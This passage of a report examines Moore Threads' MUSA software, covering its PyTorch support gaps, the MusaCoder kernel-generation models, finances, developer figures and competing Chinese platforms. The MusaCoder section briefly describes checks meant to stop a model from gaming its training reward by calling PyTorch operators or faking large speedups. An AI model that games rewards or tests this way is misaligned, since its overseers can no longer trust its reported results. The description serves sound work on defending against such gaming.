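Users can't install torch_musa or the matching build of PyTorch with the single command that normally downloads a Python package from PyPI, the public package index. According to RLinf's *Moore Threads MUSA*, a guide for users of an open-source framework that trains robot-control models, neither is on PyPI or on PyTorch's own indexes. Huawei does publish its equivalent plugin, Ascend for PyTorch, on PyPI.

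RLinf's users have to work inside a container, a packaged software environment that Moore Threads supplies with PyTorch and torch_musa already installed. RLinf's installer does not download PyTorch, because the ordinary version would replace the one that works. Moore Threads also offers installation files on torch_musa's release page, but users have to match them with the right SDK and libraries themselves.

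Other gaps appear once the software is running. Moore Threads' container includes a working copy of FlashAttention, a library of fast kernels for the attention operation in language models. But the copy doesn't provide one function under the name that the Transformers library uses, so Transformers doesn't detect FlashAttention. Users have to select a different attention method or call the kernels directly. RLinf also can't yet use vLLM or SGLang on MUSA to generate a model's answers during training, because its setup is written for the CUDA versions of both.

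The gaps in simulation matter more for Moore Threads' wider strategy. Zhang Yubo argued for full-function GPUs because one chip can simulate a robot, draw what its cameras see and train the model. In RLinf, the Moore Threads GPU only trains the model. The simulator ManiSkill needs CUDA to run physics on the GPU, so on MUSA it uses the CPU, with only one simulated environment per process. The chip has graphics circuits, but RLinf can't use them to draw the images because Moore Threads' driver lacks EGL, the interface that the simulators use to draw on a GPU without a screen. The simulators draw in software instead, which RLinf describes as considerably slower.

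### MusaCoder and the supply of new kernels

Even a complete torch_musa would fall behind, because researchers keep inventing operators. A developer can usually assemble a new operator from existing ones, but each step then reads its data from memory and writes it back. A single custom kernel that does all the steps can be much faster. For NVIDIA's hardware, the inventor or an enthusiast often writes that kernel within days. Someone then has to write or adapt it for MUSA, and few programmers know MUSA well.

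Moore Threads' approach is to have an AI model write the kernels. In *MusaCoder* (June 2026), Cheng, Lu and colleagues trained two models for this, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B. Each task gives the model a piece of PyTorch code, and the model has to write CUDA or MUSA kernels that produce the same results.

The team first trained the models on worked examples, many of which break a problem into steps, such as finding the formula for a single number, the shapes of the tensors, and the memory address each thread should read. It then had the models write many solutions to each task and trained them further on the correct ones. Keeping only the fastest solution made the models repeat a few patterns, so the team kept a varied set of four to eight.

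The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes kernels and learns from their scores. A system called MooreEval compiles each kernel, runs it on random inputs, compares the results with PyTorch's and measures the speed. A kernel that fails to compile, crashes or gets every test wrong scores −1. One that passes a fraction *q* of the tests scores −0.5 + 0.5*q*, so passing 80% gives −0.1. A fully correct kernel scores 1, plus a bonus if it is faster than PyTorch.

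A model could submit a call to PyTorch's own matrix multiplication as a new kernel. To prevent this, MooreEval searches the code for forbidden PyTorch operators, checks for them again while the kernel runs, and gives −1 to any solution that uses one. It also rejects implausibly large speedups.

Later in this stage, the model gets up to three attempts and receives MooreEval's error messages between them. To keep it from relying on retries, 75% of the score comes from the first attempt and 25% from the best, with a bonus for early success. Suppose the first kernel crashes and the second is correct but no faster than PyTorch. The score before the bonus is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5. An equally good first attempt would earn 1.

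The model also changes during training, so some of the answers it learns from come from a slightly older version. Standard filters compare how likely each word of an answer is under the two versions and average the differences. A word that has become ten times likelier then cancels out one that has become ten times less likely, and the answer seems safe to use. Cheng and colleagues instead average the size of each change, regardless of direction, and discard the answer if the average is too large. Without this filter, the larger model's success rate fell from 93.2% to 86.0%, the largest drop from removing any one component.

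The 93.2% comes from KernelBench, a public set of 250 CUDA tasks ranging from single operators to whole neural networks. Cheng and colleagues made a MUSA version, partly by converting the examples in the prompts with MUSIFY. Each model had eight attempts at every task in both versions. Pass@8 is the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel, and "faster" is the share of kernels that were correct and more than 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch in eager execution.

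| Model | CUDA: Pass@8 | CUDA: average correct | CUDA: faster | MUSA: Pass@8 | MUSA: average correct | MUSA: faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusaCoder-27B | 93.2% | 88.6% | 15.0% | 92.4% | 81.7% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.2% | 54.9% | 5.2% | 92.0% | 56.9% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.6% | 76.3% | 7.4% | 88.0% | 66.4% | 6.9% |

On the CUDA tasks, MusaCoder also beat Claude Opus 4.7, a general model from Anthropic that newer ones have since overtaken, by 93.2% to 87.2%. Its lead on MUSA is narrower than the paper's tone suggests. MusaCoder solved 231 tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 230, though MusaCoder was much more likely to be right on any given attempt. DeepSeek's result is also good for Moore Threads, since a general model with no special training in MUSA wrote correct kernels for nearly every task. This is probably because MUSA is so similar to the CUDA code in its training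 data.

MusaCoder's weak point is the speed of its kernels. Only 15.0% of its CUDA kernels were more than 1.1 times faster than ordinary (eager) PyTorch, and only 9.2% beat `torch.compile` by that margin. On the hardest CUDA tasks, which involve whole networks, 3.2% were faster than eager PyTorch. Without a custom kernel, a developer would use eager PyTorch anyway, so most of these kernels, though correct, would bring little benefit. A developer could generate eight kernels for a task, keep the fastest and fall back on PyTorch if none helped. That would work on at least 15.0% of tasks and possibly many more, but the exact share can't be worked out from the published percentages. There is no comparison with `torch.compile` on MUSA, because the team had not yet fully benchmarked it there.

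The training may be better evidence for MUSA than the kernels are. Cheng and colleagues used 64 machines with eight S5000s each, 512 cards in all. They ran Megatron, a program for training large models across many GPUs, alongside SGLang, which generated the kernels, and MooreEval, which compiled and tested them. This kind of reinforcement learning uses more of the software than ordinary training does, because the cluster has to train a model, serve it and run untrusted code in the same loop. Moore Threads' engineers can evidently keep such a loop running for models of up to 27 billion parameters. A customer might not be able to do so without their help, since RLinf still can't use SGLang on MUSA.

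Cheng and colleagues' description of the training setup omits how long training took, how much of the cards' arithmetic capacity it used and how often machines failed. The benchmark results don't compare Moore Threads' GPUs with NVIDIA's, because each kernel's speed is relative to PyTorch on the same hardware. The team writes that it ran all its experiments on the S5000 machines, but it collected performance data for the training examples with NVIDIA's Nsight tools, which analyse programs on NVIDIA GPUs. The team therefore probably used some NVIDIA hardware to make MusaCoder.

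## Developers, customers and China's dependence on CUDA, 2025 and 2026

On 5 December 2025, Moore Threads listed its shares on the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies, and their price surged. Later that month it held its first conference for MUSA developers in Beijing. The company wanted to reassure developers and its new investors that it could compete in the long run, as zhangxinyue reported in *China's Moore Threads Courts Developers as it Takes Aim at Nvidia* (2025). A year later the company has large orders and its first profit, a small one, but there is much less public evidence of people outside the company writing software for MUSA.

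### Fast growth and a thin profit

Moore Threads' revenue more than tripled in 2025, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025. The yearly figures below come from the company's annual report, 摩尔线程's *2025年年度报告* (2026). The 2026 figures come from its first-quarter filing, 摩尔线程 (2026), and from later results that 张 summarises. All figures are in millions of yuan, and 1,000 million yuan is roughly $150 million.

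| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Net profit without one-off items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 124 | −1,703 | −1,720 |
| 2024 | 438 | −1,618 | −1,633 |
| 2025 | 1,506 | −1,001 | −1,088 |
| January to March 2026 | 738 | 29 | −54 |
| April to June 2026 | 999 | −41 | −97 |
| July to September 2026 | 1,552 | 49 | 20 |

The last column leaves out income that has little to do with selling chips. In 2025 this was mostly gains on financial investments (58 million yuan) and government grants (29 million). On this stricter measure, Moore Threads made its first quarterly profit in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 1.3% of revenue, but still lost 131 million yuan over the first nine months. *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* (卜, 2026) reports that operating costs slightly exceeded revenue over those months, so the official nine-month profit of 38 million yuan depended on investment gains and other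 income.

The 1,774% growth rate in that headline is so high mainly because sales were unusually low a year earlier. Moore Threads sold only 83 million yuan of products in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 413 million the quarter before and 721 million the quarter after. Revenue rose 55% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, which is still very fast.

Sales have become less profitable, however. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, fell from 65.6% in 2025 to 53.7% in the first nine months of 2026, and works out at about 50% for the third quarter alone. The company has not explained the drop, which may reflect changes in products, customers, prices or supply costs.

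Moore Threads' cash figures are worse than its profit figures. Its operations used 3.31 billion yuan in nine months, more than its revenue for the period, according to 上海证券报 (2026), in *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头*. Over the same months, its inventory grew by 2.03 billion yuan to 3.36 billion. The company says it spent the money on expanding production and building strategic stocks. That is sensible for a firm that might lose access to its suppliers, but Moore Threads now has a lot of hardware to sell before the stock becomes outdated.

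### Large orders, few named customers

Moore Threads (摩尔线程) warns in its annual report that its revenue has depended on a small number of customers for three years. On 30 March 2026 it signed a 660 million yuan contract with one buyer for a computing cluster, equal to 44% of its 2025 revenue, according to 赵 (2026) in *摩尔线程不想只做一家 GPU 公司了？*. Sales outside China came to 1.9 million yuan in 2025, about 0.1% of the total.

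The largest known deployment is a cluster of 20,000 S5000 cards that will mainly train large models. The customer is anonymous. 张 reports that it ordered through server manufacturers and distributors, and told Moore Threads that the cards were installed and powered on. There are no training results from the cluster yet.

More is known about a cluster of about 10,000 S5000s that went into service in 2025. Its advertised speed of 10 exaflops, or 10 billion billion operations per second, is 10,000 times the peak speed of one card. The share of that peak used in training a model is a more useful figure, and Moore Threads puts it at 60% for dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, and 40% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. The company also claims a scaling efficiency of 95%, meaning that adding cards speeds up training almost in proportion. 赵 says this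 was measured with 8,000 cards. These would be good results on any hardware, but all the figures come from Moore Threads.

Named users include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that trained its robot-control model RoboBrain 2.5 entirely on S5000s. The AI infrastructure company SiliconFlow worked with Moore Threads to run DeepSeek R1 on the same card. Xu reports that in that test each card processed more than 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of users' prompts per second and generated over 1,000 tokens of answers. China Mobile uses Moore Threads' older S3000 commercially in several provinces for remote desktops, with up to 32 people sharing one card. This is a graphics product, so it doesn't test the AI software.

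The company has also said that a system using S5000s handles live traffic for a leading model developer, which it hasn't named. It has agreed with JD Cloud, the cloud business of the retailer JD.com, to build a cluster of 100,000 cards. The cluster was still a plan in October, according to 杨 (2026), *摩尔线程2026年第三季度营收达15.5亿元，同比增长1773.9%*.

That cluster might not use the S5000. 高 (2026), in *摩尔线程MDC 2026定档，10+新品首秀*, describes an upgraded card, the S6000, as crucial to clusters of this size and expects it to go on sale around the end of the year. Moore Threads may present the card at its second developer conference on 29 and 30 December 2026. The S6000 could be based on "Pinghu 1S", a follow-up to the S5000's chip listed among the research projects in 摩尔线程's annual report. If so, customers could probably keep more of their tuned kernels than if they moved to the new Huagang generation.

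### Who the 800,000 developers are

In August 2026 Moore Threads announced that its MUSA software had more than 800,000 developers. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) repeated the number without a definition. At an investor briefing on 3 September, co-founder Zhou Yuan said more loosely that the company had passed 800,000 "developers of all kinds", according to 黄's *周苑：摩尔线程MUSA生态开发者数量已突破80万名* (2026). Zhou then described Moore Academy, the company's free training platform for company programmers, researchers and students.

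The academy probably accounts for most of the total. Moore Threads said the academy had more than 450,000 "developers and learners" at the end of 2025. If the August figure continues that count, 350,000 people joined in about eight months, and the total includes students who have taken an introductory course but never compiled a MUSA program.

Few of these people can own a Moore Threads GPU. The company's desktop and edge products, including gaming cards, workstation cards and laptops, brought in 25.5 million yuan in 2025. That is about 57 yuan ($8) for each of the 450,000 developers and learners, while the AIBOOK, the company's laptop for developers, costs 9,999 yuan. Students can use a GPU at their university or in the cloud, so the number of active users can't be calculated from sales, but sales this low make it unlikely that hundreds of thousands of people regularly write code for MUSA.

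Xu puts the number of CUDA developers at roughly five million, so by these counts MUSA has about a sixth as many. The true gap is surely much wider. NVIDIA's count is also loose, but CUDA programmers have been publishing code, answering one another's questions and filing bug reports for nearly twenty years, and a beginner on MUSA benefits from this only where the two platforms behave alike.

Code accepted by outside projects is better evidence than a developer headcount. 杨 reports that by October 2026, Moore Threads claimed official support from SGLang, vLLM, RLinf and three other open-source projects. vLLM was not on the company's list in March, so this is progress. But a Moore Threads engineer contributed the llama.cpp port, and people outside the company mainly reviewed it. It would be a better sign if customers and hobbyists fixed MUSA bugs for their own purposes, as happens every day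 with CUDA.

Moore Threads seems aware of the problem. One of its engineers told Xu that the AIBOOK is mainly meant to prove the software, by giving partners hardware, drivers and tools that already work together. Universities also matter because some of their students will later choose hardware for an employer, and the company says it has introduced its technology at more than 200 of them.

### Export rules and the incentive to port

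A Chinese company with working CUDA code has little reason to port it while it can buy NVIDIA's chips. US export rules have barred NVIDIA from selling its fastest chips to China since October 2022, but the limit has changed several times. In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200, a much faster chip than those permitted until then, to approved Chinese customers. By then, Chinese authorities had spent months discouraging companies from buying NVIDIA chips.

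NVIDIA sold billions of dollars' worth of slower chips in China in 2023 and 2024, so 赵 exaggerated in June 2026 by writing that its GPUs had been almost absent from the Chinese market since 2022. But American export controls clearly still help Chinese suppliers. In its *2026年半年度报告* (2026), Moore Threads' competitor MetaX (沐曦股份) credits the controls and the growing market for Chinese technology with creating a "golden" period for domestic AI chips.

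These restrictions lower the standard a port has to meet. A partner of Moore Threads told Xu that Chinese GPUs are one or two generations behind the world's best in performance and software, but already good value for much of the work of running finished models. Buyers who can't get an H200 will accept that, but others will ask whether the Chinese card saves enough money to pay for the porting.

Either government could change its policy within months, so code that runs on both companies' GPUs is the safest investment. MUSA suits this well, as llama.cpp uses the same CUDA files for NVIDIA and Moore Threads GPUs. This compatibility is also a risk for Moore Threads, because customers who switched from NVIDIA and kept the CUDA version of their code can easily switch back.

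### The case for compatibility and the case against

Moore Threads argues in its annual report that compatibility with CUDA shortens the time customers need to adapt their programs and so protects its business against rivals. Yicai's *Hard-Tech AI Leaders Post Earnings Beat* (2026) describes the strategy as a balance of compatibility and independent innovation. China already has a great deal of CUDA code and many people who can write it. If the code and skills carry over to its chips, Moore Threads can sell chips now and spend the income on its own libraries and tools.

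Unlike Moore Threads, Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, built its software platform, CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), around its own functions and its own kernel language, Ascend C. In August 2025 Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced that the company would open CANN's source code to attract outside developers. Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and a leading figure in China's semiconductor association, went further in September 2025, urging Asian countries, including China, to stop relying on NVIDIA-style GPUs for AI and to develop their own processors for large models.

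The main objection to compatibility is that NVIDIA controls how CUDA changes. Its new functions usually suit its new hardware, and an imitator learns of them when everyone else does. Compatibility can also influence chip design. Moore Threads may have had other reasons for adopting NVIDIA's warp size in the S5000, but matching existing CUDA code was an obvious benefit.

Moore Threads' best reply is that it can follow CUDA's interface without NVIDIA's permission. The company designs its own instruction set and writes its own compiler, so NVIDIA can't switch MUSA off. Existing CUDA code will also stay the same whatever NVIDIA releases next. And Moore Threads can add functions that CUDA lacks, as it has for matrix multiplication on the S5000, though programs that use them are no longer portable.

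To use Huawei's CANN, a team with custom CUDA kernels must rewrite them in an unfamiliar language, and the result runs only on Huawei's chips, so the team is still locked in to one vendor. CANN's supporters reply that most AI developers never write kernels. They use PyTorch, where changing "cuda" to "npu" for Huawei takes about as much work as changing it to "musa", and Huawei can employ specialists to write the kernels underneath. This argument is persuasive for popular models but much less so for scientific software with a lot of hand-written CUDA.

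Sales partly support the case for native software. Cambricon, whose chips also have their own kernel language, had revenue of 6.0 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times. That was 3.5 times Moore Threads' revenue, and Cambricon made a profit of 2.3 billion yuan. Its sales show that a Chinese company can sell AI chips in large numbers without CUDA compatibility, but not how much that compatibility is worth, because Cambricon had a fast chip ready earlier than Moore Threads.

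A third approach is to write kernels in a language that works on many companies' chips, of which Triton is the best known. BAAI uses Triton in FlagOS, its open-source software for running the same models on different makers' hardware. It trained RoboBrain 2.5 on the S5000 with a version of FlagOS for robotics. This is the clearest named case of an outside organisation training on the S5000, and it relied at least partly on software designed to make the choice of chip matter less. Moore Threads has also adapted TileLang, another such language, to MUSA and published the result.

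Vendor-neutral languages such as Triton still need a good compiler for each chip, and Moore Threads' version of Triton still had gaps in 2026. Triton is also American in origin. It began as Philippe Tillet's research at Harvard before OpenAI developed it further, and much of the work on it targets NVIDIA's GPUs first. But a Triton kernel doesn't call NVIDIA's functions, so a chipmaker can make it run faster without changing the customer's code.

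### Several Chinese platforms at once

MetaX has taken nearly the same approach as Moore Threads. Its MXMACA software is highly compatible with CUDA, and the company also promotes it as easy to migrate to.

| | MUSA (Moore Threads) | MXMACA (MetaX) | CANN (Huawei) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to CUDA | Similar functions and kernel code; converts or recompiles CUDA source | Similar functions and kernel code; recompiles CUDA source | Own functions and kernel language |
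| PyTorch | Plugin outside PyPI, usually in a container; device name "musa" | MetaX's own build of PyTorch; keeps the device name "cuda" | Plugin on PyPI; device name "npu" |
| Scale | Cluster of 20,000 cards delivered; revenue of 1.74 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 | Clusters of thousands of cards in commercial use; 1.32 billion yuan | Far larger AI-chip business than either |

MetaX keeps the name "cuda", which spares its users some of the edits that torchada makes for Moore Threads. But a program then can't easily detect which company's GPU it is using, and may select a kernel that only works on NVIDIA GPUs.

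MetaX (沐曦股份) reported a net profit of 612 million yuan for the first half of 2026, but it also listed 926 million yuan in gains on financial assets, and without one-off items it lost 49 million yuan. As evidence that people use its software, the company cites more than 110 million calls to its online interfaces between February 2025 and July 2026. One automated program can make thousands of calls, so that figure is no easier to interpret than Moore Threads' figure of 800,000 developers.

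Moore Threads' and MetaX's platforms both imitate CUDA, but a program compiled for one doesn't run on the other. Biren, Enflame, Cambricon and Hygon also have their own software, and Hygon's is based on AMD's. Each company has to tune its own matrix multiplication, keep up with PyTorch and persuade projects such as SGLang to accept its code. Moore Threads had 1,009 research and development staff at the end of 2025 and MetaX has 747, and many of them must be solving the same problems for different chips. NVIDIA's engineers solve each problem for far more customers.

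This duplication probably weakens the Chinese effort. CUDA compatibility reduces the duplication in source code, because a team can maintain one CUDA version and build it for both MUSA and MXMACA, but Chinese companies then in effect share a standard that an American company controls. A shared set of Triton kernels would avoid that, and would leave each chipmaker with a compiler and fewer specially tuned kernels to maintain. One good reason to keep several suppliers anyway is that any of them could suddenly lose access to manufacturing.

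### What software cannot replace

Moore Threads depends on other companies to make its chips, package them and mount them on cards, and better software doesn't reduce that dependence. The company warns in its annual report that its place on the US Entity List restricts its purchases of American materials and its use of design tools and licensed technology with American content. Replacing a supplier may cost more, and in an extreme case new restrictions could cause revenue to fall sharply. The company also has to order early and pay part of the price in advance, which helps explain the cash it used in 2026.

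The same list of risks includes NVIDIA's lead in manufacturing experience, speed of product development and software. Moore Threads can work on software with its own engineers, but to gain manufacturing experience it needs a factory that can make advanced chips in volume and will take its orders.

MetaX has gone further than Moore Threads in domestic manufacturing, at least publicly. It says its C600 chip uses an entirely Chinese manufacturing process, and mass production began in May 2026. Domestic manufacturing gives MetaX some protection from sanctions, though the claim doesn't establish how many chips the process can produce or at what cost. MetaX's software is as close to CUDA as Moore Threads', so the C600 shows that a chipmaker can choose its software largely independently of its factory.

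Memory is a further constraint. Huashan, the S5000's planned successor for AI, is designed to use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. A few companies in South Korea and the United States make most of the world's supply, and American rules have restricted its sale to China since December 2024. If Moore Threads can't buy enough, customers will have to wait for the cards even if they have fully converted their code.
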